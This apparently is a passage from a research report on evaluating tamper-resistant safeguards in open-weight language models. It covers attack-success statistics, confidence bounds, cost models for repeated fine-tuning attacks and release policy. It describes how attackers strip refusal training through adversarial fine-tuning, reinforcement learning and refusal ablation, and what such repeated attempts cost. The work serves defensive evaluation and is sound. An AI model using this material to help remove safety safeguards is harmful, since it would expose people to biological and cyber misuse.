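The capability threshold excludes models that the attack has ruined, as does the limit that Hossain and colleagues set on lost MMLU-Pro accuracy. One general test is a reasonable stand-in for several others. When attacks in their study lowered MMLU-Pro accuracy by at least 10%, scores for instruction following, conversation, mathematics and coding usually fell too (in 79% to 89% of cases, depending on the test). Scores on a test of biology research skills did not rise and fall with MMLU-Pro accuracy, so an evaluator who attacks a safeguard against biological misuse should measure those skills directly.

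The limit should be set relative to the undefended model, because a defence such as TAR can remove much of a model's capability before any attack.

For harm, the threshold could be recovering half of what the safeguard removed. On the WMDP biology questions, guessing scores 25% and the undefended Llama-3-8B-Instruct scores 70.5%, so the halfway point is about 48%. The best reruns of the three attacks on TAR all scored above 60%, so they would count as successes.

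An evaluator who sets the threshold after seeing the scores can place it just above the highest one and report no successes. Even without that intent, the choice of threshold can change the result. RepNoise, for example, had fewer successful attacks than BECON at one threshold and more at another. Counting successes at two thresholds, both set beforehand, shows how much the count depends on the choice. If the scores fall into two well-separated groups, any threshold in the gap between them gives the same count.

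Attackers can save the model throughout a run, so the rule should count the run as a success if any single saved copy passes both thresholds. A copy that passes only one is of little use to the attacker, because it is either broken or harmless.

### The chance of at least one success

One run fails with probability 1 − *p*. If the runs are independent, all *k* fail with probability (1 − *p*)^*k*, so the chance of at least one success is

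1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*

With a success probability of 5%, the chance is 64% after 20 runs and passes 95% at 59 runs. The table gives further values.

| Success probability of one run | 5 runs | 20 runs | 59 runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 5% | 18% | 45% |
| 5% | 23% | 64% | 95% |
| 20% | 67% | 99% | over 99% |
| 50% | 97% | over 99% | over 99% |

A safeguard that stops 80% of single runs thus fails two times out of three against someone who tries five times.

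The formula applies only if changing the seed changes the run, which it did not in the original RepNoise attack code. An evaluator can check this by comparing the order of the training examples, or the final weights, between runs. It also applies only if the attacker keeps the same settings, since someone who learns from each failure may improve the odds with every attempt.

### When every run fails

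If an attack fails in all *n* runs, the estimate of *p* is zero, but the true value could be well above that. A reasonable upper limit is the largest *p* at which *n* failures in a row would still have a 5% chance of happening. That value satisfies

(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05

and solving for *p* gives

*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

This is the one-sided 95% upper limit. Evaluators who use this method will set the limit below the true value at most 5% of the time.

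| Failed runs, with no success | Upper limit on *p* |
|---|---|
| 3 | 63% |
| 5 | 45% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 20 | 14% |
| 59 | 5% |
| 299 | 1% |

If an attack fails in all *n* runs, the 95% upper confidence bound on its success rate is approximately 3/*n* when *n* is more than about 20. Many defence papers use three seeds, and three failures in three runs are compatible with an attack that succeeds more than half the time.

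A few failed runs are also weak evidence that a model will resist a persistent attacker. If *p* is at the upper limit, an attacker who makes *k* runs succeeds at least once with probability 1 − 0.05^(*k*/*n*), which is 95% when *k* equals *n*. Five failures in an evaluation therefore don't rule out a 95% chance of success for an attacker who also makes five runs.

To show with 95% confidence that the attacker's overall chance of success is at most 5%, a developer needs about 58 failed runs for every run the attacker can make. If the attacker can make five runs, the developer needs more than 290 failures. Few evaluations of a large model will include that many runs, so a claim that an attack almost never works will usually need other support, such as an understanding of why the safeguard holds.

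### Intervals from a few seeds

When some runs succeed and others fail, an interval around the average score can still be of little use. For the three RepNoise scores that Nguyen and colleagues published for the 20-epoch attack, the standard 95% interval for the mean is

32.33 ± 4.30 × 14.84/√3

or about −5 to 69. The factor 4.30 comes from the *t* distribution, which allows for estimating the standard deviation from only three values.

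A harmful score cannot be negative, so the part of the interval below zero is impossible, and the rest covers almost every result that a defended model could plausibly produce. The calculation also assumes that the scores follow a roughly bell-shaped distribution, and three values are too few to confirm this. More seeds would narrow the interval, but a developer could not tell from even an exact mean how often the attack passes a threshold.

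One of these three runs succeeded at a harm threshold of 40%. Even if all three attacked the same checkpoint, an exact 95% interval for the success probability extends from 1% to 91%.

The method for calculating an interval matters when there are so few runs. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) compares several methods on simulated yes-or-no results, with as few as three results per dataset. The paper is about benchmark questions, but the mathematics is the same if each result is an attack run. The standard method adds and subtracts 1.96 times the estimated standard error from the observed share of successes. It relies on the central limit theorem, by which averages of many independent results follow a bell curve.

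The table shows the intervals that this method and three alternatives give for five runs. All of them are two-sided, so the exact upper limit for zero successes is higher than the one-sided limit of 45% given earlier.

| Method | No success in 5 runs | One success in 5 runs |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0% to 0% | −15% to 55% |
| Wilson | 0% to 43% | 4% to 62% |
| Bayesian, uniform prior | 0% to 46% | 4% to 64% |
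| Exact (Clopper–Pearson) | 0% to 52% | 1% to 72% |

If an attack fails in all five attempts, the standard method estimates a success rate of zero with no uncertainty. In simulations by Bowyer and colleagues, the method's intervals contained the true value too rarely. Even with 100 results per dataset, its 95% intervals did so only 92.5% of the time. They recommend the Wilson or Bayesian interval because both contained the true value at close to the intended rate, while exact intervals are wider than necessary. The exact limit is still useful for claiming that a safeguard holds, because it errs towards caution.

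The Bayesian method starts from a prior, a view of how likely each value of *p* is before any runs. The uniform prior treats all values from 0 to 1 as equally likely. With this prior, after *n* failures and no successes, an attacker who makes *k* runs has an estimated chance of *k*/(*n* + *k* + 1) of succeeding at least once. For five failures and five attempts, this is 45%, whereas the upper limit allowed a chance as high as 95%. An evaluation could usefully report both, the 45% as a best guess and the 95% as a pessimistic bound. With so few runs, however, the best guess depends heavily on the prior.

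Small counts are also weak evidence for ranking defences. Suppose an attack succeeds in all three runs against one defence and in none of three against another. If the defences were equally good and three of the six runs succeeded, all three successes would be against the same defence 10% of the time. With five runs against each defence, an equivalent split would happen by chance less than 1% of the time.

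Counting discards information. BECON's three scores after 20 epochs were all far below 40, but three scores of 39 would give the same upper limit of 63%. Anyone confident that the runs form a single group can use the scores to justify a much lower limit, but otherwise the higher limit is safer.

### Separating attack seeds from defence seeds

The calculations so far apply to a single checkpoint. If a developer trains several copies of a model with different defence seeds, an attack may be much more likely to succeed on some copies than on others, and the average success probability can be misleading.

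Suppose an attack never works on half of all trained copies and works 40% of the time on the other half. The average success probability is 20%. If every copy had that probability, the chance of at least one success in ten runs would be 89%. But for a randomly chosen copy, the chance is 50%, because half of the copies never break and the other half almost always break within ten runs.

The average therefore makes a random copy look more vulnerable to repeated attacks than it is. It also hides that the method produces two kinds of copy, resistant and vulnerable. Releasing a vulnerable copy is much riskier than the average suggests, so a developer who can identify a resistant copy should release that one.

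Attacking many copies once each can't reveal this. A single attack on a new copy succeeds with probability 0.2 whether all copies are alike or half of them are safe, so the results look the same. A yes-or-no outcome with an average probability of 0.2 always has a variance of 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16. In the mixed case, 0.04 of this comes from differences between copies and 0.12 from differences between runs on the same copy. Separating the two parts requires at least two attacks on some of the copies.

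A nested design does this. The evaluator trains several copies with different defence seeds and attacks each one several times, using fresh attack seeds for every copy. The results are reported copy by copy. With six copies and ten attacks on each, the two cases would usually look quite different:

| | All copies at 20% | Half at 0%, half at 40% |
|---|---|---|
| Expected number of successes in 60 runs | 12 | 12 |
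| Expected number of copies with no success | 0.6 | 3.0 |
| Chance that three or more copies have no success | 2% | 66% |

The number of copies that survive every attack therefore provides information that the total does not. A crossed design, which uses the same attack seeds on every copy, can also show whether some attack seeds are unusually effective on all copies. The nested design tries more attack seeds in the same number of runs.

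Runs on the same copy tend to have similar outcomes, so the 60 runs are not independent observations of the method. In the mixed case, the standard error of the average success probability is 9.3 percentage points, whereas treating the runs as independent would give 5.2.

Bowyer and colleagues studied the same problem in benchmarks where several questions share one reading passage. They simulated a different success probability for each passage and found that, with little data, the standard intervals were too narrow even after a common correction for grouping. A Bayesian model that includes the groups is a better choice. In a tampering test, each copy would be a group.

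A nested design is meant for judging a defence method. If the developer picks the copy that did best for release, the results will overstate that copy's resistance. For example, if an attack works 30% of the time on each of six copies, there is a 16% chance that at least one copy will survive all ten of its runs. The upper limit on the attack's success rate for that copy would be 26%, below the true 30%. The developer should calculate the limit from new runs made after choosing the copy.

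### Lucky checkpoints and lucky scores

An attacker who succeeds only because of a lucky random seed can still keep the resulting checkpoint. An evaluator should therefore not dismiss a successful run as an outlier just because nine others failed.

Luck in scoring is different, because a checkpoint that scored high by chance is no more harmful than it was before the test. Suppose 20 runs all produce models that would give harmful answers to 37% of questions in the long run, and the threshold is 40%. With 699 questions, the standard error is about 1.8 points, so each model has roughly a 5% chance of reaching the threshold by luck. If the errors are independent, the chance that at least one of the 20 does so is 64%. An attack that really works 5% of the time has the same chance of succeeding at least once in 20 runs, so we can't tell the two cases apart from the first set of scores.

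Scoring the apparent successes again can help distinguish real successes from models that passed by chance. A model whose true score is 37% has a 5% chance of passing a second test of the same length, while a model clearly above the threshold will nearly always pass.

The second test should use new questions, because repeating the same ones corrects for randomness in how the model words its answers but not for a set of questions that happens to suit that checkpoint. The evaluator should also repeat the capability test, since a damaged model can pass it by luck too. Hossain and colleagues measured capability with 560 questions in the revised version of their study. At an accuracy of 44%, the standard error is about two points, nearly half the permitted loss of 4.4 points.

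This matters more as the number of checkpoints grows. In the 40-trial searches by Hossain and colleagues, the effect is probably small where an attack raised harmfulness from near zero to above 0.8, but it could change the ranking of two models with similar scores.

Re-scoring only the successes would bias the estimate of *p* downwards, because it removes false successes but leaves false failures. To avoid this, an evaluator can re-score every run that ended near the threshold, on either side, and use the new results for the count.

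### Forecasting successes too rare to see

Since ruling out rare successes takes so many runs, a method that predicts them from a small sample would be useful. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) developed one for a different problem in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*. A developer may test a model with a thousand queries, but users will send it millions, some of which may produce dangerous answers that never appeared in testing.

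The method uses the fact that each query has its own probability *pᵢ* of producing the unwanted behaviour. Even if the model refuses every time in a test, this probability may be 1 in 1,000 for one query and 1 in 10 million for another. When a model answers *n* queries once each, the chance that the behaviour appears at least once is

1 − (1 − *p*₁)(1 − *p*₂)…(1 − *pₙ*)

This is the earlier formula for repeated runs with a different probability each time. The risk comes largely from the few queries with the highest probabilities, so estimating it means predicting how high those probabilities will be in a much larger set of queries.

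Jones and colleagues convert each probability to a score,

ψ = −log(−log *pᵢ*)

which rises as *pᵢ* rises. They then use a result from extreme value theory, the mathematics of the largest values in a sample. For many distributions, the logarithm of the share of queries with a score above ψ falls roughly along a straight line at the high end. The researchers fit this line to the ten highest scores in the test and extend it to find the score that only one query in, say, 100,000 would exceed.

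In a test on queries designed to elicit dangerous chemical or biological information, the method used 100 to 1,000 queries to predict the highest probability among 10,000 to 90,000. Its forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time and too low 34% of the time. A simpler method, which fitted a bell curve to all the scores, forecast too low 72% of the time. This difference matters because underestimates are the more dangerous error here.

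The method seems to carry over well to fine-tuning. Each attack seed would take the place of a query. After each run, the evaluator would calculate the probability *pᵢ* that the attacked model gives a fixed harmful answer. This is easy to compute because −log *pᵢ* is the model's total loss on that answer. The evaluator could then fit a line to the ten most harmful runs and use it to estimate the highest probability among 1,000 runs.

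One obstacle is that the method needs at least 100 test results to be worth using, and fine-tuning a model 100 times takes far more compute than querying it 100 times. If the attack fails in all 100 runs, simple counting already gives an upper bound of 3% on its success probability. A forecast would help only with estimating the probability of rarer successes, or with predicting how harmful they would be.

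The runs may fall into two groups, which is a more serious problem. Extending the line assumes a gradual progression from the most harmful failures to the successes. If a successful run instead escapes a plateau where the others remain, the failed runs may contain no sign that success is possible. When each run has a 2% chance of success, there is a 13% chance that 100 runs will all fail, and a line fitted to their scores could then miss the successful group.

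The forecasts also depend on test and deployment queries coming from the same distribution. Jones and colleagues did not test attackers who adapt their queries to the model. An attacker with the weights can change the data, software and length of training, which alters the distribution of outcomes. Small changes of this kind turned an unreliable attack on TAR into one that succeeded with every seed, so a forecast based on the unreliable version would not have applied to the reliable one.

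The estimate also has to be more precise than a forecast of a very rare event, where being within a factor of ten is useful because the possible probabilities range from one in a thousand to one in a billion. For a tampering attack, a factor of ten can be the difference between a 5% and a 50% chance of success, which is most of the range that evaluators need to distinguish.

Jones and colleagues suggest saving compute by no longer sampling from queries that are unlikely to be among the most dangerous. The equivalent for fine-tuning would be stopping unpromising runs early. For TAR, this might discard runs that would have succeeded, because runs of the same attack can look alike for hundreds of steps before they diverge.

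The method is better suited to a single attacked checkpoint. A model that still refuses most harmful requests after an attack may occasionally comply, and the attacker can ask as often as they like. Forecasting from a few hundred test questions could show whether the model is likely to comply eventually. The forecast would make the post-attack score more informative, but would not replace repeated runs for estimating *p*. To test the method directly on attack seeds, one could run several hundred attacks on a small model, forecast from 100 of them, and compare the forecast with the rest.

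### What an evaluation should report

Besides the worst result, which Qi and colleagues already ask developers to report, readers need the following to estimate the success probability:

- The checkpoint, the attack configuration and the software, along with what the seed controlled and how the evaluator checked that the runs differed.
- The thresholds for harm and capability, the points in each run at which the evaluator measured them, and confirmation that both were set beforehand.
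- The harm and capability scores of every run, including failed ones, with no run left out as an outlier.
- The number of successes and the number of runs, with a Wilson or exact interval, or the one-sided upper limit if no run succeeded.
- The number of trained copies and the results for each one, if the claim is about a defence method and not a single checkpoint.
- How the evaluator chose the attack configuration and the checkpoint, and which runs came after that choice.
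- The results of re-scoring on new questions, for both harm and capability.

For example, an evaluator might report that two of ten runs on a released checkpoint passed both thresholds, that both passed again on new questions, and that the Wilson interval for the success probability is 6% to 51%. Even at the lower end of that interval, an attacker who makes 20 runs has about a 70% chance of at least one success.

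## What rare successful attacks mean for releasing weights

Suppose a developer publishes a model's weights because an attack on its safeguard succeeds in only 5% of runs. The usual objection is that an attacker needs only one success. How serious this objection is depends on how much a run costs, what the attacker gains from a success, and what the attacker could already do with existing models.

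### Why one success can be enough

An attacker who has the weights trains the model on their own or rented hardware, where nobody else sees the failures. A failed run uses some time and computing, but the attacker can immediately start another from the same file.

Attackers don't need to repeat a success either. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) point out in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* that one altered copy can give many users a model with weakened safeguards. Concordia AI, a social enterprise for AI safety, and the Chinese developer Z.AI produced the framework jointly. People already share such copies widely. Casper and colleagues count thousands of open-weight language models fine-tuned specifically to disable safeguards, and they note that hosting platforms can struggle to find and remove models that break their rules.

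The developer can respond by publishing a more tamper-resistant version, but the old one stays in circulation. A company can release a closed model's weights at any time, but it cannot withdraw them afterwards.

The developer's risk therefore depends on the total number of runs that everyone makes. Suppose 100 people each attack a model five times, with a success probability of 1% per run. Each person has about a 5% chance of succeeding, but the chance that at least one does is over 99%. If that person shares the result, the other 99 can use it too. To show by testing alone that 500 runs have at most a 5% chance of producing a success, the developer would need about 29,000 test runs, all of them failures.

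### What repeated attempts cost

If a run costs *c* and succeeds with probability *p*, an attacker needs 1/*p* runs on average. The expected cost of the first success is therefore

*c*/*p*

and a success probability of 5% multiplies the attacker's cost by 20.

The dollar amount depends on *c*. Casper and colleagues estimate that even when a model resists thousands of fine-tuning steps, an attack of that length may take only minutes and cost tens of dollars. The table assumes $50 per run.

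| Success probability of one run | Expected cost of the first success | Cost of enough runs for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | $50 | $50 |
| 50% | $100 | $250 |
| 20% | $250 | $700 |
| 5% | $1,000 | $2,950 |
| 1% | $5,000 | $14,950 |

Even at 1%, many individuals could afford the expected cost. Twenty half-hour runs take only ten hours on one machine, or half an hour on 20 machines. The fine-tuning attacks in *Deep Ignorance* were longer, at about 17 hours each on two graphics processors, so running 20 of them on the same two processors would take about two weeks.

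The attacker also has costs that don't grow with the number of runs, such as collecting training texts and writing the software. If these come to *F*, the expected total is *F* + *c*/*p*. With *F* at $10,000 and *c* at $50, lowering the success probability from 100% to 5% raises the total by only 9%, from $10,050 to $11,000.

Casper and colleagues consider it unclear how far the need for training data holds attackers back. It probably doesn't hold them back much when they are removing ordinary refusal training. In *The Safety Gap Toolkit*, Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned models on just 51 harmful requests with compliant answers, and the models then answered most dangerous questions.

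The formula overstates the cost for an attacker who can recognise a failing run early and stop it. If each failed run costs only a tenth as much as a full one, the expected cost at a 5% success probability drops from 20*c* to 2.9*c*. Stopping runs early wouldn't have worked in the repeated attacks on TAR, where the loss was high in all five runs for the first 500 steps.

The formula also assumes that the attacker never changes the configuration. The factor of 1/*p* no longer applies to an attacker who finds a more reliable one, as Qi and colleagues did for TAR. So *c*/*p* estimates the cost better for someone who follows a published recipe without understanding it than for an expert.

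### Where the argument weakens

Attacks are harder to repeat when each run is expensive. Fine-tuning and running the largest open-weight models takes a lot of computing power and expertise, so Tse and colleagues expect the misuse risk from these models to come mainly from well-resourced groups. If a run costs $1 million and has a 5% chance of success, an attacker should expect to spend $20 million to succeed once, and a group that can afford only one run has a 95% chance of failing. A single rich group could still publish its result, but the people who download it would need the hardware to run it.

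An attacker must also be able to recognise a success. This is easy when the goal is to remove refusal training, because the model either answers harmful questions or doesn't. It is harder when the goal is to recover expert knowledge, because a wrong answer can look convincing to someone who doesn't know the field.

If 5% of runs succeed, and an attacker's check accepts every successful model but also 10% of failed ones, only 34% of the models that pass will work. Adding a second, independent check with the same error rates would raise this to 84%. Public tests such as WMDP help the attacker, since WMDP's thousands of questions easily separate a model that guesses from one that gets 60% right. But a good score doesn't prove that the model's practical instructions are sound, and an attacker without expertise may discover flaws in them only after an expensive failure in the laboratory.

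Some attacks remove the safeguard but leave a less useful model. Dombrowski and colleagues had a language model grade answers to harmless trivia questions before and after an attack. Fine-tuning typically lowered the ratings by 10 to 30 percentage points, with smaller losses in larger models. However, refusal ablation, which removes a direction associated with refusing from the weights, had little effect on quality. It requires no training, so there is no order of examples for a seed to change. A defence that makes fine-tuning unreliable is of little use if an attacker can remove the safeguard with refusal ablation instead.

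The last possibility is that the attack never succeeds on a particular checkpoint, however many times it is run. This is hard to show. If all *n* runs fail, the 95% upper limit on the success probability *p* is roughly 3/*n*, so the developer can claim only that the attacker's expected cost is at least about *nc*/3, where *c* is the cost of one run. After 60 failed runs, for example, the developer can claim that the expected cost is at least about 20 times that of a single run.

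The developer has to spend about three times as much on testing as the cost they can claim to impose on an attacker. This is affordable for a small model, because 299 failed runs at $50 each cost about $15,000. But the developer can then guarantee an expected cost to the attacker of only about $5,000, and only for the configuration tested. For a very large model, both the guaranteed cost and the developer's testing bill would be higher.

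### Average-case safety and worst-case security

Qi and colleagues distinguish average-case safety from worst-case security. Average-case safety concerns ordinary users, who may accidentally weaken a safeguard when they fine-tune a model for a harmless purpose. Worst-case security means that no attacker, however determined, can remove the safeguard. They judge RepNoise and TAR by the worst case because both defences were built for it and because failing to stop misuse could allow a disaster.

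A safeguard that fails in 5% of fine-tuning runs is much better at protecting honest users than at stopping deliberate attackers. If 1,000 honest users fine-tune a model and 5% of them unknowingly lose the safeguard, the other 950 still have a safe model, which is a large gain if most of them would otherwise have lost the safeguard. Someone attacking on purpose would need 20 runs on average instead of one.

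The two aims overlap because accidents can help attackers. Dombrowski and colleagues describe a user who fine-tunes on harmless data and then publishes the model or offers it over the internet. In the example, people who never ran an attack could have access to 50 weakened models.

Qi and colleagues use a comparison with residential safes to argue that a safeguard that withstands only limited attacks can still be worth having if its developer states the limits. The TL-15 rating specifies which tools a safe resists and for how long. A similar rating for weights could specify the attacks, the cost of a run and the number of runs that failed. The analogy is imperfect because fifteen minutes of resistance is valuable when an alarm may bring the police, but nobody interrupts an attack on downloaded weights.

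Casper and colleagues argue more generally that enough fine-tuning on enough data can undo any safeguard, so the realistic goal is to make harmful fine-tuning sufficiently burdensome. Such a barrier could deter many people. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), many users will lack the skill or incentive to remove safeguards, and the concern is with highly motivated attackers.

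In the cost model, an attacker with a 5% chance of success per run has a 64% chance of succeeding at least once in 20 runs. The safeguard therefore works best against casual attackers, who give up early. These attackers also benefit most from a copy that someone else has broken, so much of the protection disappears once a persistent attacker shares one. The protection lasts longer if successful attackers keep their broken copies private, as a criminal group might do to avoid attention.

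Qi and colleagues also accept that a defence could be valuable if it made attacks harder on average, even without improving worst-case security. But it is not yet known whether current methods can make attacks hard enough to matter. Casper and colleagues are not sure that developers can build meaningful barriers to misuse this way at all.

### OpenAI's worst-case test

A developer can avoid relying on the safeguard by testing what the model could do without it. As of March 2026, Casper and colleagues knew of only one frontier open-weight model, OpenAI's gpt-oss, whose developer had reported adversarial fine-tuning tests from before its release. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) ran these tests on a near-final checkpoint of the 120-billion-parameter version and describe them in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*.

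They imagined an attacker with technical expertise, good training software and a computing budget of at most several million dollars, who could not build a comparable model from scratch. The attack mainly used reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and the training program strengthens whatever behavior earns a reward. Rewarding compliance with unsafe requests brought the refusal rate close to zero. With mild tuning of the settings, the model maintained its performance on general benchmarks such as GPQA, a set of difficult science questions.

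Wallace and colleagues then tried to make the model as capable as possible in biology and cybersecurity. For biology, they trained it on specialist material and let it search the web. For cybersecurity, they trained it on 264 challenges from hacking competitions and gave it a computer terminal.

The main yardstick was o3, a closed OpenAI model that the company had judged to be below the "High" capability level in its safety policy. In biology, a model reaches that level if it gives novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats. The results were as follows:

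| Test | Result for the maliciously fine-tuned model |
|---|---|
| Four internal biology tests | One point above o3 on one test, below it on the other three |
| Four external biology tests by the non-profit SecureBio | Similar to o3 on average, and about 3 to 5 points above the open-weight DeepSeek R1-0528 with web search |
| Professional hacking challenges | Slightly better than before the attack, but within the margin of error, and below o3 |
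| Simulated computer networks | No task solved without hints |

Much of the improvement in biology came from removing refusals and adding web search. The attack did little to improve performance in cybersecurity, where the original model had not refused the test tasks. Most of its failures there came from general weaknesses, such as poor time management and giving up too early. Wallace and colleagues report that their results contributed to OpenAI's decision to release gpt-oss.

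They describe the biology attack as "an incremental RL run" and do not say how many times they repeated any of the training or which seeds they used. Their confidence intervals come from resampling the models' answers, so they account for chance variation in the test but not in training. A second training run could produce a score outside those intervals.

More seeds could not have changed the finding about refusals much, since the attack had already removed nearly all of them, but they could have raised the estimate of what the model can do. If final scores had a standard deviation of two points between training runs, the best of five runs would score about 2.3 points above the average run. That is enough to overturn a narrow lead by o3, but it is unlikely to make a model good at hacking if it solved none of the network tasks. Wallace and colleagues say their attack may also have fallen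 short of the model's limits for other reasons, including small training sets and simple tools. Better data or tools might well raise scores more than choosing the best of several seeds.

They also considered an attacker who keeps the same model and retries each hacking task. Their formula for the share of tasks solved after *k* attempts is

1 − (1 − *p*)^(*k*^α)

which is the formula for repeated runs with an exponent α that allows for attempts that tend to fail together. Fitting it to their results, they estimated that the model would need 367 attempts per task to solve 75% of the professional challenges. They think so many attempts may be feasible when searching public code for weaknesses, but would probably deter someone trying to stay unnoticed on a live system. Tampering with downloaded weights resembles the search through public code, because failures alert nobody.

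Testing the model without its safeguard makes the safeguard's success rate less important. If the model poses an acceptable risk without the safeguard, the developer can publish the weights whether an attack works in 5% or 100% of runs. If the model could help cause a catastrophe, a 5% success probability is far too high, and no affordable number of tests can show that the probability is low enough. The exact success probability *p* matters most between these cases, where the possible harm is serious but limited, and making attackers do 20 times as many runs on average would prevent a good part of it.

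### What a failed safeguard exposes

The possible harm depends on the model's abilities, which Dombrowski and colleagues tried to measure separately from its willingness to help. They estimate a model's effective dangerous capability as

accuracy on WMDP × share of dangerous requests fulfilled

and define the safety gap as the difference between this number after and before an attack. They calculated it for the Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 families, with models from 0.5 to 405 billion parameters.

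In biology, the Llama models' accuracy rose with size from about 55% to about 85%, and removing the safeguards hardly changed it. But removing them raised compliance with dangerous requests from typically under 5% to as much as 95%. At 95% compliance, a model with 55% accuracy would score 0.52 (accuracy times compliance), and one with 85% accuracy would score 0.81. Most of the original models scored below 0.05 whatever their size, so tests with the safeguards in place would not have shown the difference between small and large models.

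The gap therefore widens as models grow. If two models of different sizes have safeguards that fail in 5% of runs, the larger one exposes more capability when its safeguard fails. An attack success probability that is tolerable for a small model may therefore be too high for a large one, although large models also cost more to attack, which reduces the risk.

The measure is flawed as an absolute scale. WMDP questions have four options, so a model that guesses at random and complies with 95% of requests would still score about 0.24. Dombrowski and colleagues call the measure a proxy and note that it may overestimate the danger if models answer harmful questions less accurately than harmless ones. It is more useful for comparing models of the same family.

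They also didn't test any tamper-resistant models, so their results show what is at stake when refusal training fails, but not how often a sturdier safeguard would fail. Their toolkit searches automatically over attack settings, because Qi and colleagues had shown how much small changes in settings matter. A developer could use it to attack the same model with many seeds and report the size of the gap and how often an attack produces it.

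### What existing models already allow

If an older open-weight model is just as capable and has only ordinary refusal training, breaking it costs *c*, and few attackers will pay 20*c* to break the new one instead. The new safeguard then prevents little harm, but publishing the new weights also adds little marginal risk, which is the extra risk a release creates beyond what people can already do.

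The concept played a large part in US policy. *Policy Approaches and Recommendations*, part of a 2024 report by the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), compares restricting open weights, monitoring them, and accepting or promoting openness. The agency concluded that the government should not restrict them "at this time" but should monitor the risks and be ready to respond. According to the law firm Akin Gump's summary, *NTIA Releases Report on Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024), the agency analyzed the risks specific to open weights rather than the risks of AI in general.

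Nextgov's *NTIA advocates open AI model weights in report to White House* (2024) quotes NTIA as calling marginal risk "extremely difficult" to quantify. The agency also warned that evidence strong enough to justify restrictions might arrive only after models with the dangerous capabilities exist. For open weights, that could be too late to stop the first such model from spreading.

OpenAI's study shows how much the choice of baseline matters. Wallace and colleagues fine-tuned gpt-oss but not the rival open-weight models, so they probably underestimated what attackers could already do with those models and overestimated what gpt-oss would add. They also compared gpt-oss with a version of o3 trained to be helpful with any request, as a stand-in for what an attacker might get by tricking the public version. But OpenAI can monitor o3's users and close their accounts, so an open-weight model with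 the same score can pose a greater risk.

Small increases can also add up. If each new open-weight model scores three points above the best existing one, no single release looks like a large step, but ten of them raise the level by 30 points. Wallace and colleagues warn of this and recommend considering absolute risk as well. Likewise, a developer who accepts a weak safeguard because older models are just as easy to break sets the baseline for the next release.

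How quickly the baseline rises depends partly on how far open models lag behind closed ones. Casper and colleagues cite estimates from 2024 and 2025 that the best open-weight models trail by 6 to 12 months, and conclude that these models could soon cross critical capability thresholds. The lag may have changed since those estimates were made. If it is still 6 to 12 months, open-weight models may have a dangerous capability within about a year after a closed-model developer reports it.

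The decision to release weights should also take the benefits into account. NTIA (2024) argues that open weights make AI tools more widely available to small companies, researchers, non-profit organisations and individuals. Tse and colleagues add that people can run the models where sensitive data must stay on site or the internet connection is unreliable, and can adapt them to languages that large companies neglect. Security teams can use them on their own machines to find and fix weaknesses. Independent researchers can also check a developer's claims. Qi and colleagues could rerun the attacks on the original RepNoise and TAR checkpoints only because the developers had published them.

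These benefits don't depend much on whether the safeguard works, but a defence can reduce them. TAR's poor performance in mathematics harms every honest user, while its protection matters only for the few who would misuse the model. A developer may therefore be better off publishing a somewhat less capable model without such a defence than a damaged one with a safeguard that fails in one run in 20.

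### Testing before release

The European Union's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) has a chapter on safety and security for models that pose the most serious, "systemic" risks. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, describes the Code as a voluntary tool to help companies comply with the EU's AI Act. Companies that sign it commit to fully assessing a model's systemic risks before they place it on the market. They must define in advance which risks they will accept, and if the assessed risk is too high, they must add protections and assess the model again.

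A developer could include repeated tampering tests in such criteria, for example by requiring 59 failed runs of each important attack before counting a safeguard as protection. The Code also calls for companies to review their safety framework at least every 12 months, or sooner if protections have become materially less effective. After such a review, a developer can repair a closed model, but if another seed is found to break a published checkpoint, the developer can improve only later releases.

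Tse and colleagues draw the same conclusion because developers lose control of a model once they release its weights. They recommend a wider margin of safety for open-weight models, so that capability results trigger extra precautions earlier than they would for a closed model. They consider where people will use the model, who might misuse it, which capabilities it offers, and how well society could cope with the consequences. The probability that an attack run succeeds is mainly relevant to who might misuse the model, because a state can afford far more runs than an individual.

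Casper and colleagues found in March 2026 that the field had no standard procedures yet for tampering tests. They warned that without common tests, developers may be tempted to add superficial safeguards that happen to pass. This is easier when a test requires only one run, because a developer can report only the seed with which the safeguard held.

Releasing a model in stages would give developers more evidence before they release the weights, which is irreversible. According to the law firm Gilbert + Tobin, the Code's examples of safety measures include first giving registered users access over the internet, then widening access only after successful monitoring. Developers can also let these users fine-tune the model on the company's machines. Casper and colleagues note that a developer preparing an open release would usually not want to restrict the data users train on at this stage, because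 it aims to observe realistic misuse.

Such a trial could produce many more tampering runs than the developer's own team could, with different data and seeds, and the developer could count the successes. But the most dangerous attackers have a reason to stay away, because if they know the weights will soon be public, they can wait and attack unobserved. Failed attacks in the trial are therefore weaker evidence of tamper resistance than the same number of failed deliberate tests.
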